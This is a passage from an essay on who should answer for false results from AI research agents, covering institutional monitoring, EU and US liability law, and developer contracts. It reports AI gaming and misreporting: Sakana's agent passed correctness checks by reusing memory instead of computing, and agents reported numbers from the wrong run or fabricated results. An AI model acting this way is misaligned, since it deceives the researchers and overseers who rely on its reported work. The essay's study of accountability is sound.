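The university's most powerful choice may be which model to license. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of agents' success at scientific tasks, in which the base model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4 per cent of the explained variance and the scaffold for 1.5 per cent. That study measured success rather than honesty, but the models in *Into the Unknown* also differed greatly in integrity. Although a university cannot retrain a model that never passes an integrity check, it can stop licensing it.

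The university can also set its scaffold to save execution logs, or require access to them in its contract if the agent runs on the vendor's computers. A large research university could compensate the other group for its $150,000, which most scientists could not do.

Workloads and promotion criteria are harder for outsiders to regulate. Arlen and Kraakman note that employees have more reason to break the law if their pay depends on short-run profits, and they cite evidence that some corporate crimes are more common in firms that reward people this way. Promoting researchers by their number of papers creates a similar pressure. A regulator can require logs, but it can hardly write a rule to stop a head of department from repeatedly asking a researcher why a colleague published twice as much. Strict liability gives the university a reason to reduce this pressure, because the university pays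 for the resulting errors, whatever their cause.

Some of the usual benefits of firm liability disappear when the worker is a machine. Arlen and Kraakman describe four ways in which it can reduce wrongdoing:

- The firm punishes employees itself, for example by dismissing them.
- It takes preventive measures, which make a wrong harder to commit or less rewarding.
- It takes policing measures, such as monitoring and reporting, which raise the chance that a wrong comes to light.
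- Its own exposure convinces employees that it will carry out its threats.

Punishment and threats do not affect an agent, so the university has to rely on prevention, by choosing a better model or catching false numbers before it releases the results. Policing is still useful, mainly because it exposes errors that got through and may make the supervising scientist more careful.

### Duties that already exist

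Dutch research institutions already have duties of this kind. Since 2018, the Netherlands Code of Conduct for Research Integrity has bound the institutions that sign it to explicit responsibilities. NWO-I, which runs several national research institutes, describes duties for training and supervision, research culture, data management, publication, and ethical standards and procedures. Researchers should also be able to discuss their mistakes without fearing the consequences.

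A revised code of conduct for science takes effect on 1 January 2027. Bergshoeff (2026), in *Nieuwe gedragscode voor wetenschap benadrukt ‘eigenheid en autonomie’*, reports that it gives institutions more responsibility and calls on them to specify which technologies, including AI tools, researchers may use.

The consultation draft, *Conceptversie NGWI 2026* (2025), listed 33 such duties. An institution had to write guidelines on AI and make sure that researchers were able to avoid tools that fell short of the code, and did so. It had to provide storage for data and software so that others could check the research, analyse its own integrity risks, and set aside enough time and money. The draft also told researchers to use only technologies that work in a known and scientifically validated way, unless they are developing or testing the technology itself. A university that took these requirements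 seriously would struggle to approve an agent that had failed the integrity check on all fifteen papers in *Into the Unknown*.

The draft was much weaker on enforcement. People could bring complaints only against individual researchers, and there was no established procedure for complaints against institutions. Institutions had to report each year on how they met their duties, but they could postpone any duty by setting a later date for it in a plan. If the university in the running case had been Dutch and had kept no logs, the other group could have complained about the scientist who signed the paper but not about the missing logs.

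Other authorities are taking similar steps. The Danish Agency for Higher Education and Science's *Danish Code of Conduct for Research Integrity* (2026) replaced a 2014 edition, partly to account for AI. Cursor's *Rathenau warns against irresponsible AI use in science* reports that the Rathenau Institute, which studies technology and society in the Netherlands, has called on universities to adopt clear guidelines.

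US institutions have no such duty, since the Office of Research Integrity lets them decide whether to adopt a policy on generative AI. A university that adopts one makes it easier to judge its scientists but does not necessarily take on any obligation itself.

### Standards that apply before harm occurs

Spector-Bagdady compares research integrity with two other systems that govern American medicine. A patient suing for malpractice has to show an injury, so a careless doctor who hurts nobody is not liable. Research misconduct is also reviewed only after the event, and a finding depends on the accused's state of mind.

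Rules for research on human subjects require researchers to obtain consent, or a review board's exemption or waiver, before they begin. Anyone who skips these steps breaks the rules even if no participant is harmed. The rules grew out of the Tuskegee syphilis study, in which US government researchers deceived Black men and kept them from treatment between 1932 and 1972.

Spector-Bagdady wants rules for generative AI under which, if accepted practice is to disclose that AI produced a figure, failing to disclose it should have consequences whether or not the figure is false. Besides making accidents more common, AI makes deliberate fabrication harder to prove. In one experiment, researchers had GPT-4 invent a clinical dataset that favoured one kind of surgery over another, and the data looked authentic to experts.

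The proposal concerns researchers, but it would work at least as well for institutions. An inspector can check at any time whether a university keeps its agents' logs, without waiting for someone to discover a false result or asking what anyone knew.

One dispute shows what such a duty could add. In 1986 Thereza Imanishi-Kari, David Baltimore and colleagues published a paper on the immune system of mice. A junior biologist in Imanishi-Kari's laboratory, who spent a year trying to reproduce the work, challenged the data. Investigators found disorganized records scattered around the laboratory. The journal retracted the paper in 1991, but the accused researchers were eventually cleared of misconduct. Spector-Bagdady observes that their lack of intent did not help the people who had relied on the paper. An institutional duty to keep usable records would have applied regardless of intent.

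### A reason not to look

An institution that investigates itself and must answer for what it finds has a reason not to look for fabrication. In the Kreipke case, Wayne State never investigated the laboratory's senior scientist, which suggests how self-investigation can go wrong.

Arlen and Kraakman show that strict liability can make the problem worse. In their example, a securities firm considers recording its brokers' phone calls. The recordings would discourage some fraud, but they would also provide evidence of any that still took place, and the firm would have to pay for that fraud. This worry is realistic, since the US government used the trading firm Princeton Newport's own records and taped calls in a case against it.

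They illustrate the point with a firm whose employees commit five wrongs if it does not monitor them, each with a one-in-five chance of discovery. If the penalty for each discovered wrong is F, the firm expects to pay 5 × 1/5 × F, or F. Monitoring cuts the number of wrongs to three but raises the chance of discovery to one in two, so the firm expects to pay 3 × 1/2 × F, or 1.5F, plus the cost of monitoring. The firm is therefore better off not monitoring. A larger penalty makes monitoring even less attractive, because the extra 0.5F in expected penalties grows with F.

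The same reasoning applies to agent logs, but a log can be both a preventive and a policing measure. It is preventive when the university uses it to correct a paper before publication. It becomes a policing measure if the university keeps it afterwards, because other people can use it to find errors that got through. Strict liability encourages the university to check the log but discourages it from keeping it, so a university that considered only its budget would check the numbers and then delete the log.

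In the invented example from earlier, outsiders discovered one false result in ten. Suppose they would discover three in ten if the university kept its logs and had to hand them over on request. The table compares a flat penalty of $100,000, equal to the harm, with a scheme that charges $1.5 million for a false result without logs and $333,333 for one with logs. It includes the $500 cost of tracing.

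| What the university does | False results | Share discovered | Cost per project, flat penalty | Cost per project, two penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tracing and no logs | 20% | 10% | $2,000 | $30,000 |
| Traces numbers, then deletes the logs | 8% | 10% | $1,300 | $12,500 |
| Traces numbers and keeps the logs | 8% | 30% | $2,900 | $8,500 |

Under the flat penalty, deleting the logs saves the university $1,600 per project. Raising the penalty to $1 million would increase this saving to $16,000. The example assumes that keeping logs does not make anyone more careful, though in practice it might, since scientists would know that others could read them. But because keeping logs triples the rate at which false results are discovered, it would have to prevent more than two-thirds of the remaining false results before the university gained anything.

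### Lower penalties for those who monitor and report

One solution is to make the institution pay only if it fails to monitor its agents. It then has nothing to fear from its own records, and it will monitor whenever doing so costs less than the expected penalty for not doing so. But like any negligence rule, this would let a careful institution run too many agent projects.

Arlen and Kraakman therefore favour what they call a composite regime, which sets a high penalty but lowers it for firms that monitor, investigate and report properly. The lower penalty still equals the harm divided by the chance of discovery. In the example, that is $100,000 divided by 0.3, or $333,333. A university that traces its numbers and keeps its logs would then pay an average of $8,000 per project, equal to the harm from its remaining false results. Keeping the logs becomes the cheapest of the three options.

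A duty to audit also makes a university's promise to audit more believable. Arlen and Kraakman note that brokers can't tell whether anyone will listen to the recordings, so they may ignore a threat to do so. Scientists may likewise doubt that their university will ever audit a log, since an audit costs money and can only reveal problems. They have more reason to believe it will if the university would face a much larger penalty for not auditing.

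Spector-Bagdady's approach is a cheaper way to get universities to keep logs. Suppose a funder inspected 5 per cent of projects and fined the university for any missing logs. Even with the flat penalty of $100,000 for a false result, a fine of just over $32,000 for missing logs would outweigh the $1,600 gain from deleting them. The fine can be fairly small because an inspector who opens a project will always notice that its logs are missing, whereas most false results are never discovered.

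Both schemes require someone to decide how much monitoring is enough. Arlen and Kraakman accept that courts may set the standard too low or too high, but argue that even a poorly defined duty will lead to some monitoring, whereas strict liability may lead to none. For agents, the basic duty is fairly easy to define, because a log either exists or it doesn't, but it is much harder to judge whether anyone has read it properly.

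American companies have dealt with such duties since 1991, when federal sentencing guidelines began to reduce fines for organizations with compliance programmes. Arlen and Kraakman thought the guidelines gave firms too little incentive to monitor and report. *Organizational Misconduct* explains that courts and agencies usually judge a company's care by whether it has internal structures "ostensibly designed" to detect wrongdoing. A university could pass a similar test by setting up an AI integrity office, an online course and an archive, even if nobody ever opened the archive.

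Leniency for institutions can also harm their staff. William Laufer (1999), in *Corporate Liability, Risk Shifting, and the Paradox of Compliance*, describes how a movement to reward "good citizen" corporations encourages prosecutors to pursue subordinate employees instead of the company. A university that could lower its penalty by reporting a false result might name the postdoctoral researcher who signed the paper, putting that researcher back in the moral crumple zone. To guard against this, the reduction could depend on handing over the log and correcting the paper, not on finding someone to blame.

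Individuals may still need to face some risk when the institution answers for the agent. *Battle for our Souls* (2022) argues that the law can deter misconduct in organizations only if both companies answer for everything their employees do wrong and individual wrongdoers face a substantial risk of conviction. But that argument is about people who knowingly break the law, and it applies much less to a scientist who missed a wrong number in a table.

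### Small laboratories and people without an institution

A tracing system costs about the same to set up whether a laboratory runs two projects a year or fifty. If the system costs $25,000 a year, a university with fifty projects pays the $500 per project in the example. A laboratory with two projects pays $12,500 for each, slightly more than the $12,000 of harm the system prevents, so requiring the system there would be wasteful. A penalty of $1.5 million would also exceed everything a small laboratory owns. If large penalties became the norm, some small laboratories would stop using agents, including careful ones.

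The burden on a small laboratory is lighter if the law treats keeping logs and checking them as separate duties. Storing a log is cheap, and any laboratory could do it. Checking a paper against the log is expensive, but a funder or a group of universities could do it as a shared service. The small laboratory would then have to keep the log and hand it over, and would face the higher penalty only if it did not.

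Many people who use research agents have no institution. The Dutch draft covered guest researchers and external doctoral candidates who take part in an institution's research or publish under its name, but not someone who runs a downloaded model at home and posts the paper on a preprint server. That person usually lacks insurance and a university's resources. If only institutions had to answer, such people would face no rules, and a scientist could avoid the university's checks by running the agent on a personal account.

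### The Deloitte refund

In at least one prominent case, an organization that used AI repaid part of its fee over false material in its work. The Australian government hired the local branch of the consulting firm Deloitte for about A$440,000 to review a computer system that automatically penalizes welfare recipients. After the report came out in July 2025, Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited academic works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version that disclosed the use of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and in October it agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. The government department said the report's substance and recommendations had not changed.

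The case shows how much easier it is to get money back under a contract than to prove misconduct. The department had paid for a report and could complain that it was defective. It did not have to prove what any consultant knew, which would have been the central issue in a misconduct inquiry. It also did not matter whether a person or a machine had invented the references, because Deloitte had promised the report and delivered it under its own name.

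The group that spent eight months on the false 94.1 per cent has no such contract. It read a paper that the university had published for anyone to use, and in most places it would struggle to show that the university owed it anything. Deloitte's refund also depended on the fee, not on any harm to people who relied on the report. The errors in that report came to light because an outside expert happened to recognize that some of the references were wrong, which is much easier than noticing that a plausible score came from another test. The refund is therefore weak evidence that institutions would pay for false results in science, or that the threat of paying would make them check.

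Universities already have contracts with the bodies that fund them. A funder could write into its grants that the university must keep the logs of any research agent and repay part of the money if a main result turns out to have no source in them. It could ask for less if the university found the error first and reported it. The other group would still be out of pocket, but the university would have something to lose, and the funder could enforce the clause without a new law.

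## What happens when the model developer answers?

A grant condition can make a university repay money over a false result, but it doesn't bind the company that trained the model. Only that company can change how the model behaves in every laboratory at once. In the invented example, the company could also take the cheapest precaution, the $200 training fix, but it had little reason to pay for the fix unless someone could hold it responsible for the results.

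### The developer as co-author

*Scientific Muse and Misuse* (Cohen Ganot, 2025) makes the fullest argument for holding developers responsible for scientific papers. The argument starts from control. Copyright law gives rights to whoever makes the creative choices in a work, and tort law, which deals with compensation for harm, places duties on whoever can best prevent it. Cohen Ganot concludes that a party that controls a work and profits from it should also pay for the damage it does.

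Scientific journals link credit to responsibility. Under ICMJE's rules, an author must contribute substantially to the research, help to draft or critically revise the paper, approve the final version, and agree to answer for its accuracy and integrity. An AI model cannot agree to answer for a paper, but the company that developed it can, because a company has legal rights and duties. Cohen Ganot argues that in some circumstances the company could also meet the other three conditions. Neither ICMJE nor most US journals forbid naming the developer as an author, and some papers already list corporations or research centres.

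The proposal applies only when the model contributed substantially. If a laboratory used the model only to speed up routine work, the researchers would remain the sole authors. If the model supplied something they could not have found themselves, its developer might join them as co-author and share the liability for misconduct. Researchers would answer for a model's predictions only if they had enough control over it. Cohen Ganot expects this to make research more transparent and to encourage AI companies to fund more research.

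The main example is a search for antibiotics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Researchers trained a model on about 39,000 compounds that they had labelled by how well each worked against MRSA, a drug-resistant bacterium. The model then screened 12 million commercially available compounds, and the researchers tested the promising ones in the laboratory. Their paper, published in December 2023, named no AI company. Cohen Ganot objects that if the predictions were wrong, the researchers would be liable for a model they did not fully control.

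### Where the argument fails

The MIT example is a poor fit for the argument. According to the article, the researchers trained the model themselves and examined how it made its predictions. They did much of a developer's work, so it was reasonable for them to answer for the model. A laboratory that licenses a finished commercial model is a better test, and there the argument has several weaknesses.

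The most serious objection is that the developer does not see or approve the paper. Cohen Ganot replies that a company could approve papers implicitly, as happens with papers that have a great many authors. But a physicist in a large collaboration has chosen to join it, knows what it studies and can object before submission. A company whose model drafts thousands of papers would be approving work it had no chance to read. If signing a paper means vouching that it fairly represents the evidence, as Pennock argues, the company's signature would give readers no such assurance.

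It is also unclear whether supplying a model counts as contributing to a particular study. Cohen Ganot cites US Department of the Interior guidance that providing materials or specimens is an important contribution but does not merit authorship. A model does much more than a specimen, but the developer finished its part before the project began, and what the model did afterwards depended on the laboratory's question, data and instructions.

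Another premise is that whoever holds the rights in a paper should bear the liability. But many developers, as Cohen Ganot acknowledges, have chosen not to claim copyright in what their models produce. A developer could therefore avoid liability by declining the rights, and those with the least reliable models would have the most reason to decline.

A developer would be hard to investigate for misconduct, even as a co-author. A university committee has no authority over a software company's staff. Under the US federal rules, the committee would also have to show that someone acted at least recklessly, which would be difficult because the engineers who trained the model had never heard of the paper.

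A developer's control over training is a good reason to make it pay towards the harm from false results in general, but not to call it the author of any one paper. That control affects how often its agents report wrong numbers, but not which papers contain them. Car makers similarly answer for faulty brakes even though they weren't in the car.

### What European law covers

Product liability holds manufacturers strictly liable for harm their defective products cause. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 and explicitly counts software as a product. Pliauskaite (2024), in *EU Product Liability Directive Reform*, lists AI systems and software as a service among the products the directive covers, so it includes models that customers reach only over the internet.

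Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. The new rules apply to products that reach the market after that date, so a model released in November 2026 generally stays under the old ones.

The directive would help someone suing a large AI company. A court can order the company to disclose evidence. It can also presume that the product was defective or that it caused the damage, if the claimant shows this is likely and the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult. The company cannot exclude its liability by contract.

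However, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property they do not use exclusively for work, or loss of data they do not use professionally. According to the directive's preamble, purely economic loss is not enough by itself. Most of the harm that a false result does to other scientists is purely economic.

| Harm | Claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| The other group wastes eight months and $150,000 on the false 94.1 per cent | No: the loss is purely economic |
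| A laboratory follows a false protocol and wrecks its microscope | No: the laboratory uses the microscope only for work |
| An agent corrupts a laboratory's research data | No: the data are professional |
| A patient suffers an injury from a treatment that relied on a false result | Possibly, if the patient can link the injury to a defect in the agent |

Even the patient would have a difficult case. The directive does not treat information as a product, so the claim would have to concern the agent, not the paper. The developer could also point out that a scientist, a journal and a doctor all had a chance to catch the error.

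The EU's AI Act relies on regulators and fines, and gives nobody a right to compensation. It also exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. A purpose-built research agent might qualify for this exemption, but a general model that a company sells to everyone does not, so its developer still has duties such as documenting the model.

A third measure, the AI Liability Directive, might have come closer. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 for claims based on fault under national law, which can include economic loss and claims by organizations. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The other group would therefore depend on national law,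 which varies. French courts, for instance, are more willing than German ones to compensate purely economic loss.

### What American law covers

In California, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The state enacted this rule, *Civil Code section 1714.46*, as Assembly Bill 316, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Some developers had tried the defence before then, according to the law firm Baker Botts. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *AB 316 (Krell)*, lists the state's labour federation among the bill's supporters, and lists the technology lobby TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce as its opponents.

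The rule applies to the developer, the university and the scientist, so none of them can blame the agent. They can still blame one another, because the California Civil Code lets a defendant present evidence of other people's fault. They can also dispute whether they caused the harm or could have foreseen it. In the running case, the developer would argue that the scientist only had to compare the table with the results file to catch the fabrication, and a court might well agree.

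The statute also doesn't create a new right to compensation. To get its $150,000 back, the other group would first need a valid claim, and California courts generally refuse to award damages for purely economic loss in negligence cases. In 2019 the state's supreme court ruled against local businesses that had lost income when a huge gas leak drove residents out of a Los Angeles neighbourhood, because the businesses had suffered no injury or property damage. A laboratory that wasted its time on a false paper is in a similar position.

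Two bills introduced in the US Senate in 2025 would move the law in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act, from Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers over defective designs or missing warnings. It would also restrict contract terms that waive those rights. Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from lawsuits over errors when licensed professionals, such as doctors and lawyers, use their systems to serve clients. In return, developers would have to publish how the model works and where it tends to fail.

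Most scientists need no licence and have no clients, so the RISE Act would probably not apply to them. But like the journals' rule, it makes the professional answer for the tool. In exchange, it at least requires the developer to publish a list of known failures, which would be useful to a supervising scientist.

### What the contracts say

Developers' terms place the responsibility on the customer. The terms that OpenAI and Anthropic used in 2025 required customers to evaluate the output, with human review where appropriate, before using or sharing it. Neither company guaranteed that the output was accurate. The licence for The AI Scientist v2, one of the two systems that Luo and colleagues examined, offers the software without any warranty and goes further by requiring users to disclose prominently that AI helped to produce the paper.

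Both companies did agree to defend business customers against claims that the output infringed someone's copyright or other intellectual property, but not against claims that the output was false. The difference probably reflects what customers asked for, since many businesses were worried about copyright lawsuits. This shows that a developer can take on a risk from its model's output if enough customers insist.

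Both companies also generally capped their liability to business customers at about a year's fees. Suppose the laboratory in the running case had paid $3,000, and the developer could lose no more than that over a false result. In the invented example, where one in ten false results is discovered, the training fix would then save the developer only $30 per project (0.1 × 0.1 × $3,000). The fix costs $200, so the developer would not make it unless the sanction exceeded $20,000.

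Cohen Ganot argues that the law should not allow companies to escape in this way. Courts would examine agreements between researchers and AI companies, and could cancel those that unfairly released the company from responsibility. This part of the proposal doesn't depend on making the company an author, and it would be more useful than authorship. It would not help outsiders, though, because a clause between the developer and the university doesn't stop them from suing. They lack a legal ground for the claim.

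The people who build research scaffolds take a similar view to the developers, but have been open about their systems' faults. After Luo and colleagues criticised Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, builders of both systems repeated that humans have to supervise them. *AI科研智能体违反科研诚信准则* (Jones, 2026), a Chinese translation of a *Science* news story, reports that Agent Laboratory's co-developer Samuel Schmidgall called the study important and supported its proposal that journals require the full execution logs of papers written by agents, because reviewing the text alone is no longer enough. Jeff Clune pointed out that The AI Scientist watermarks its papers to identify their origin.

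These answers are constructive, but they mostly leave the work to others. A watermark shows readers that an agent wrote the paper, which is a reason to be careful, but it does not make the numbers more accurate. The step that picks the best experiment is shown test scores, a flaw that only the scaffold's maker can fix for every user, and neither builder is reported to have promised to fix it.

### When Sakana ran its own agent

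Companies have answered for their agents' false results when they ran the agents themselves. In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, an agent that writes low-level programs for Nvidia's graphics chips. Sakana reported that these programs ran 10 to 100 times as fast as standard code. Within about a day, outside programmers tried the published code and found that one of the most impressive examples was slower than the standard version.

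Sakana's agent had exploited a flaw in the software that tested its work. Some of its programs could pass the correctness check without doing the calculation, by reusing memory that still held the right answer. Sakana publicly acknowledged the cheating and apologised. It also strengthened the tests and said it would revise the paper.

Sakana built the scaffold around other companies' language models, so it is not quite a model developer in this case. It was also the deploying institution, and its researchers signed the paper, so it could not pass the blame to a customer. It controlled the faulty test software, so it could fix it at once. The companies that had trained the models did not have to explain anything.

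### OpenAI's mathematics papers

OpenAI has acted as developer, institution and supervising scientist at once. In August 2026 it published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a set of results from an unreleased model. OpenAI's staff prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then translated each argument into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs. OpenAI declined to claim human authorship because the system had generated the arguments, but it said "we take responsibility for their correctness".

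This is close to the arrangement Cohen Ganot proposes, except that the company saw and approved the papers before they came out. It also shows that someone can accept responsibility for a result without claiming to have thought of it.

OpenAI's promise did not cover all of other researchers' concerns. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, the mathematician Steven Miller complained that a proof about packing balls in high-dimensional space relied on an argument from his 2016 paper and presented it as new. Francesco Fournier-Facio, of the University of Cambridge, thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit earlier work on another of the problems. He blamed the publicity, which had claimed the problems had seen no progress for at least a decade. OpenAI corrected that wording and promised small updates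 to the paper.

Miller called this research misconduct, which includes plagiarism under the US federal definition. But a company that funds its own mathematics research falls outside the main federal rules and has no outside committee to investigate it, so OpenAI largely decided for itself what it was responsible for.

OpenAI's next release, on 6 October, was far larger, with 722 manuscripts that reported progress on 372 problems. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI warned that the papers were at different stages of verification. *OpenAI Math* (2026), a guide to part of the collection, quotes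 the company's statement that some results without a Lean version "could have issues".

Less than 24 hours after releasing 722 manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three of them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction on which the other two depended. OpenAI attached an explanation to each withdrawn paper and revised 14 others, for example by repairing proofs and correcting statements, according to 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026). A spokesperson said OpenAI tries to correct errors quickly and withdraws papers it cannot repair.

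This was extremely fast by the standards of scientific publishing. OpenAI had every manuscript and could withdraw one without asking a co-author or a journal. It had also prepared for corrections. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* mentions a procedure for revising the papers, and the company had consulted AGMAI, an independent group of nine mathematicians. AGMAI accepts no payment for the work and stresses that companies remain responsible for their own decisions.

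Both cases suggest that a company will answer for its agent when its own name is on the result and outsiders can check it quickly. No law forced Sakana or OpenAI to act. They corrected the record, explained the error and suffered some embarrassment, but they did not face a misconduct inquiry or have to compensate anyone. In the running case, the developer's name is not on the paper, and the error took eight months to surface. The Sakana and OpenAI cases are therefore weak evidence of how a developer would respond to false results in its customers' papers.

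### What a machine-checked proof changes

Mathematics is unusual because a computer can check some of its results completely. A small program, the kernel, accepts or rejects each step of a Lean proof. If it accepts the whole proof, the reader doesn't have to trust the model, the company or a referee. In the precaution formula, the chance of catching a false step rises to nearly one, with very little effort from the reader.

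Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, notes that about 45 per cent of the 722 October papers came with Lean code and that none of the three withdrawn papers did. Without such a check, a proof can be hard to judge. Earlier, in February, OpenAI released its model's attempts at ten research problems, and OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledged that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, the company had been confident about one attempt that experts later judged incorrect.

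Checking proofs also removes much of the problem of selective reporting, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on how many other attempts failed. OpenAI published progress on fewer than one in ten of the problems it had tried. If these had been experiments, readers would need to know about the failures.

Readers still have to confirm that the computer checked the right statement. Of 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, according to the Xena post quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026). One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had never said that the computer checked the whole result, but a reader who saw "Lean" beside the title could easily have assumed so.

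This resembles misattribution in an experimental paper. The code proves a true statement, and the mistake would be to present it as proof of a different one. Comparing the proved statement with the claimed one takes expertise, but much less time than checking a long proof. Lean also cannot check whether an idea came from somebody else's paper, so it would not have settled Miller's complaint.

Most of science has no equivalent of machine-checked proof. A program can confirm that a score of 94.1 follows from a file of predictions and labels, but only if it has the file and the paper's set of images has been identified. It can't check whether the images show what the laboratory's researchers think they show. A developer can reasonably promise that its machine-checked theorems are correct, but it would be rash to promise the same for a cell-imaging study it has never seen.

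### Uses that nobody foresaw

Developers can object that they do not know how customers will use a general-purpose model. The company in the running case could not have predicted this experiment, and it would seem harsh to make it answer for every unusual way laboratories use its product.

A developer can predict that agents will sometimes misreport results without knowing which experiments they will write up. Agents report numbers from the wrong run in physics, chemistry and computer science, and benchmarks now measure how often they break rules against this kind of misreporting. Under product liability law, a product generally has to be safe for uses that its maker could reasonably foresee, and writing up an experiment is an obvious use of an agent sold for research.

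The objection is much stronger when the customer makes the error more likely. A laboratory might mislabel its data files or forbid the agent to report failure, the kind of instruction that made undisclosed fabrication more common in the tests by Yang and colleagues. The developer should then pay less or nothing, though this would require evidence of what the laboratory told the agent.

### Models with no one to sue

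Some developers publish their model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can download and run it. The developer may be in another country, may have earned nothing from the download, and cannot repair copies already on other people's computers. Users can also make the model less honest by retraining it. If the developer is a small academic group, someone who sues it and wins might collect nothing.

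The EU directive deals with part of this problem. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, and it treats a company that substantially modifies a product as its manufacturer. A company that retrains a downloaded model and sells it as a research agent could therefore be liable, while the volunteers who wrote the original would not.

Liability may also drive laboratories towards free models if commercial developers raise their prices to cover the risk, and free models may produce false results more often. Suppose that a commercial model produces false results in 10 per cent of projects and a free one in 40 per cent. Liability leads the commercial developer to cut its rate to 5 per cent, but also to raise its price. The risk of false results then falls by 5 percentage points for each project that stays with the commercial model and rises by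 30 for each that switches. If more than one project in seven switches, liability increases the total number of false results.

The objection is serious, even though these figures are invented and many universities would not switch to a much worse model to save money. The natural remedy is to make the institution answer when it runs a model that has no reachable developer, since it chose the model. It would then have to account for the missing guarantee when comparing prices.

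### Scaffolds from someone else

Holding the model's developer responsible may also punish the wrong company. The misuse of test scores that Luo and colleagues found came from the design of the scaffolds. In the Sakana case, the faulty software belonged to Sakana. Better training might have kept the model from exploiting either weakness, but the scaffold's maker could have removed the weakness more easily.

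For physical goods, product liability law has a workable way to divide responsibility between manufacturers and their suppliers. If a car's brakes fail because of a bad valve, the injured person can claim against the car maker or the valve maker. If the valve was sound and the car maker fitted it badly, the valve maker owes nothing. The same approach would make the seller of a complete research agent answer for the whole product, and the model's developer only for defects in the model.

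It is harder to apply to agents because the two kinds of defect are difficult to tell apart. A scaffold may cut off an old message that recorded which images the agent had used, and the model may then fill the gap with a guess, so that both contribute to a false number. When one company makes both the scaffold and the model, as OpenAI and Anthropic do for their own agents, the customer does not have to work out which one failed.

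### Slower progress, and who can spread the cost

The broadest objection is that liability would slow science. In the invented example, 10 per cent of projects still produce a false result after the training fix. If all of these were discovered, the developer would owe an average of $10,000 per project and would have to charge for it. Many useful projects are not worth that much to the laboratory that runs them.

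Stopping such projects would spare other people $10,000 in expected harm, but it would also remove the benefits of research to people who never pay for it. A developer that had to cover all the harm from false results but received only a small part of the value of true ones would offer too little help with research. It might ban research uses or train its agents to refuse difficult work.

Cohen Ganot's hope that companies would invest more if they shared the credit is unlikely to offset this, because a developer can already gain prestige by publishing its own results, as OpenAI does. A better reply is that a developer liable for false results would not have to pay when an agent reports that it could not finish the test. The cheapest way for a developer to reduce its liability may therefore be to reward honest reports of failure in training, which would not require its agents to attempt less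 ambitious work.

The strongest argument for making developers answer is that only they can change the training of a commercial model, and they can spread the cost across all their users. If a fix costs $20 million and the model handles 100,000 research projects, the cost is $200 per project. With a million projects, it falls to $20. A university with fifty projects would have to spend $400,000 on each to pay for the same fix alone.

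A developer can spread the cost of compensation in the same way. If one false result in ten is discovered and the developer pays $100,000 for each one discovered, the errors that remain after the fix cost it an average of $1,000 per project, which it can add to the price. A supervising scientist who was liable instead would rarely have to pay, but the bill would be ruinous. The developer also receives complaints from many laboratories, so it can discover that its model tends to confuse two test sets even if each laboratory sees only one strange mistake.

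Under a flat charge, careful laboratories pay as much as careless ones, and a scientist who knows that the developer will pay has less reason to open the results file. But the developer could instead offer a discount to institutions that trace their numbers. In the example, tracing would reduce the developer's expected payments from $1,000 to $400 per project, so it could take up to $600 off the price without losing money. Tracing costs the university $500, so both could gain from the deal, provided the developer could confirm that the university did the tracing.

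## How can a false result be traced to the party at fault?

A rule that holds the maker of the defective part liable requires proof of which part was defective if either the model or the scaffold could have produced the false number. Negligence and misconduct rules require similar proof of which person was at fault. Everyone in the running case can agree that 94.1 is wrong and still disagree about why. The model may have misread the results file, the scaffold may have cut off the message that named the set of images, or the scientist may have swapped two rows while editing the draft. Strict liability for the university would avoid the question at first, but it would come up again once the university tried to recover the money from someone else.

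### The evidence an inquiry needs

| Evidence | What it could show in the running case | Who usually holds it | How it can disappear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution log | Which run produced 94.1, and what the agent read before writing the table | Institution, or the vendor if the agent runs on its computers | Automatic deletion |
| Prompts and standing instructions | Whether anyone told the agent to finish at all costs | Scientist, institution and scaffold's maker | Someone edits them and keeps no old copy |
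| Model version | Which model to test | Institution has the name, developer has the model | The developer updates or retires it |
| Scaffold code and settings | Whether the scaffold cut off earlier messages | Scaffold's maker and institution | An update overwrites them |
| Random seeds | Whether the experiment gives 94.1 again | Institution, in the agent's code | The agent never saves them |
| Record of human edits | Whether the scientist changed the table | Scientist | The final draft replaces the earlier ones |

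*Paper Pilot* (2026) proposes a record that would link every reported number to its code version, seed, computing environment, logs and outputs, and to a hash of the data (a short code that changes if anyone alters the file). The record would also list the new claims in each draft and what the human in charge of the manuscript decided about them. So far the proposal is only a list of fields, with no software to enforce it.

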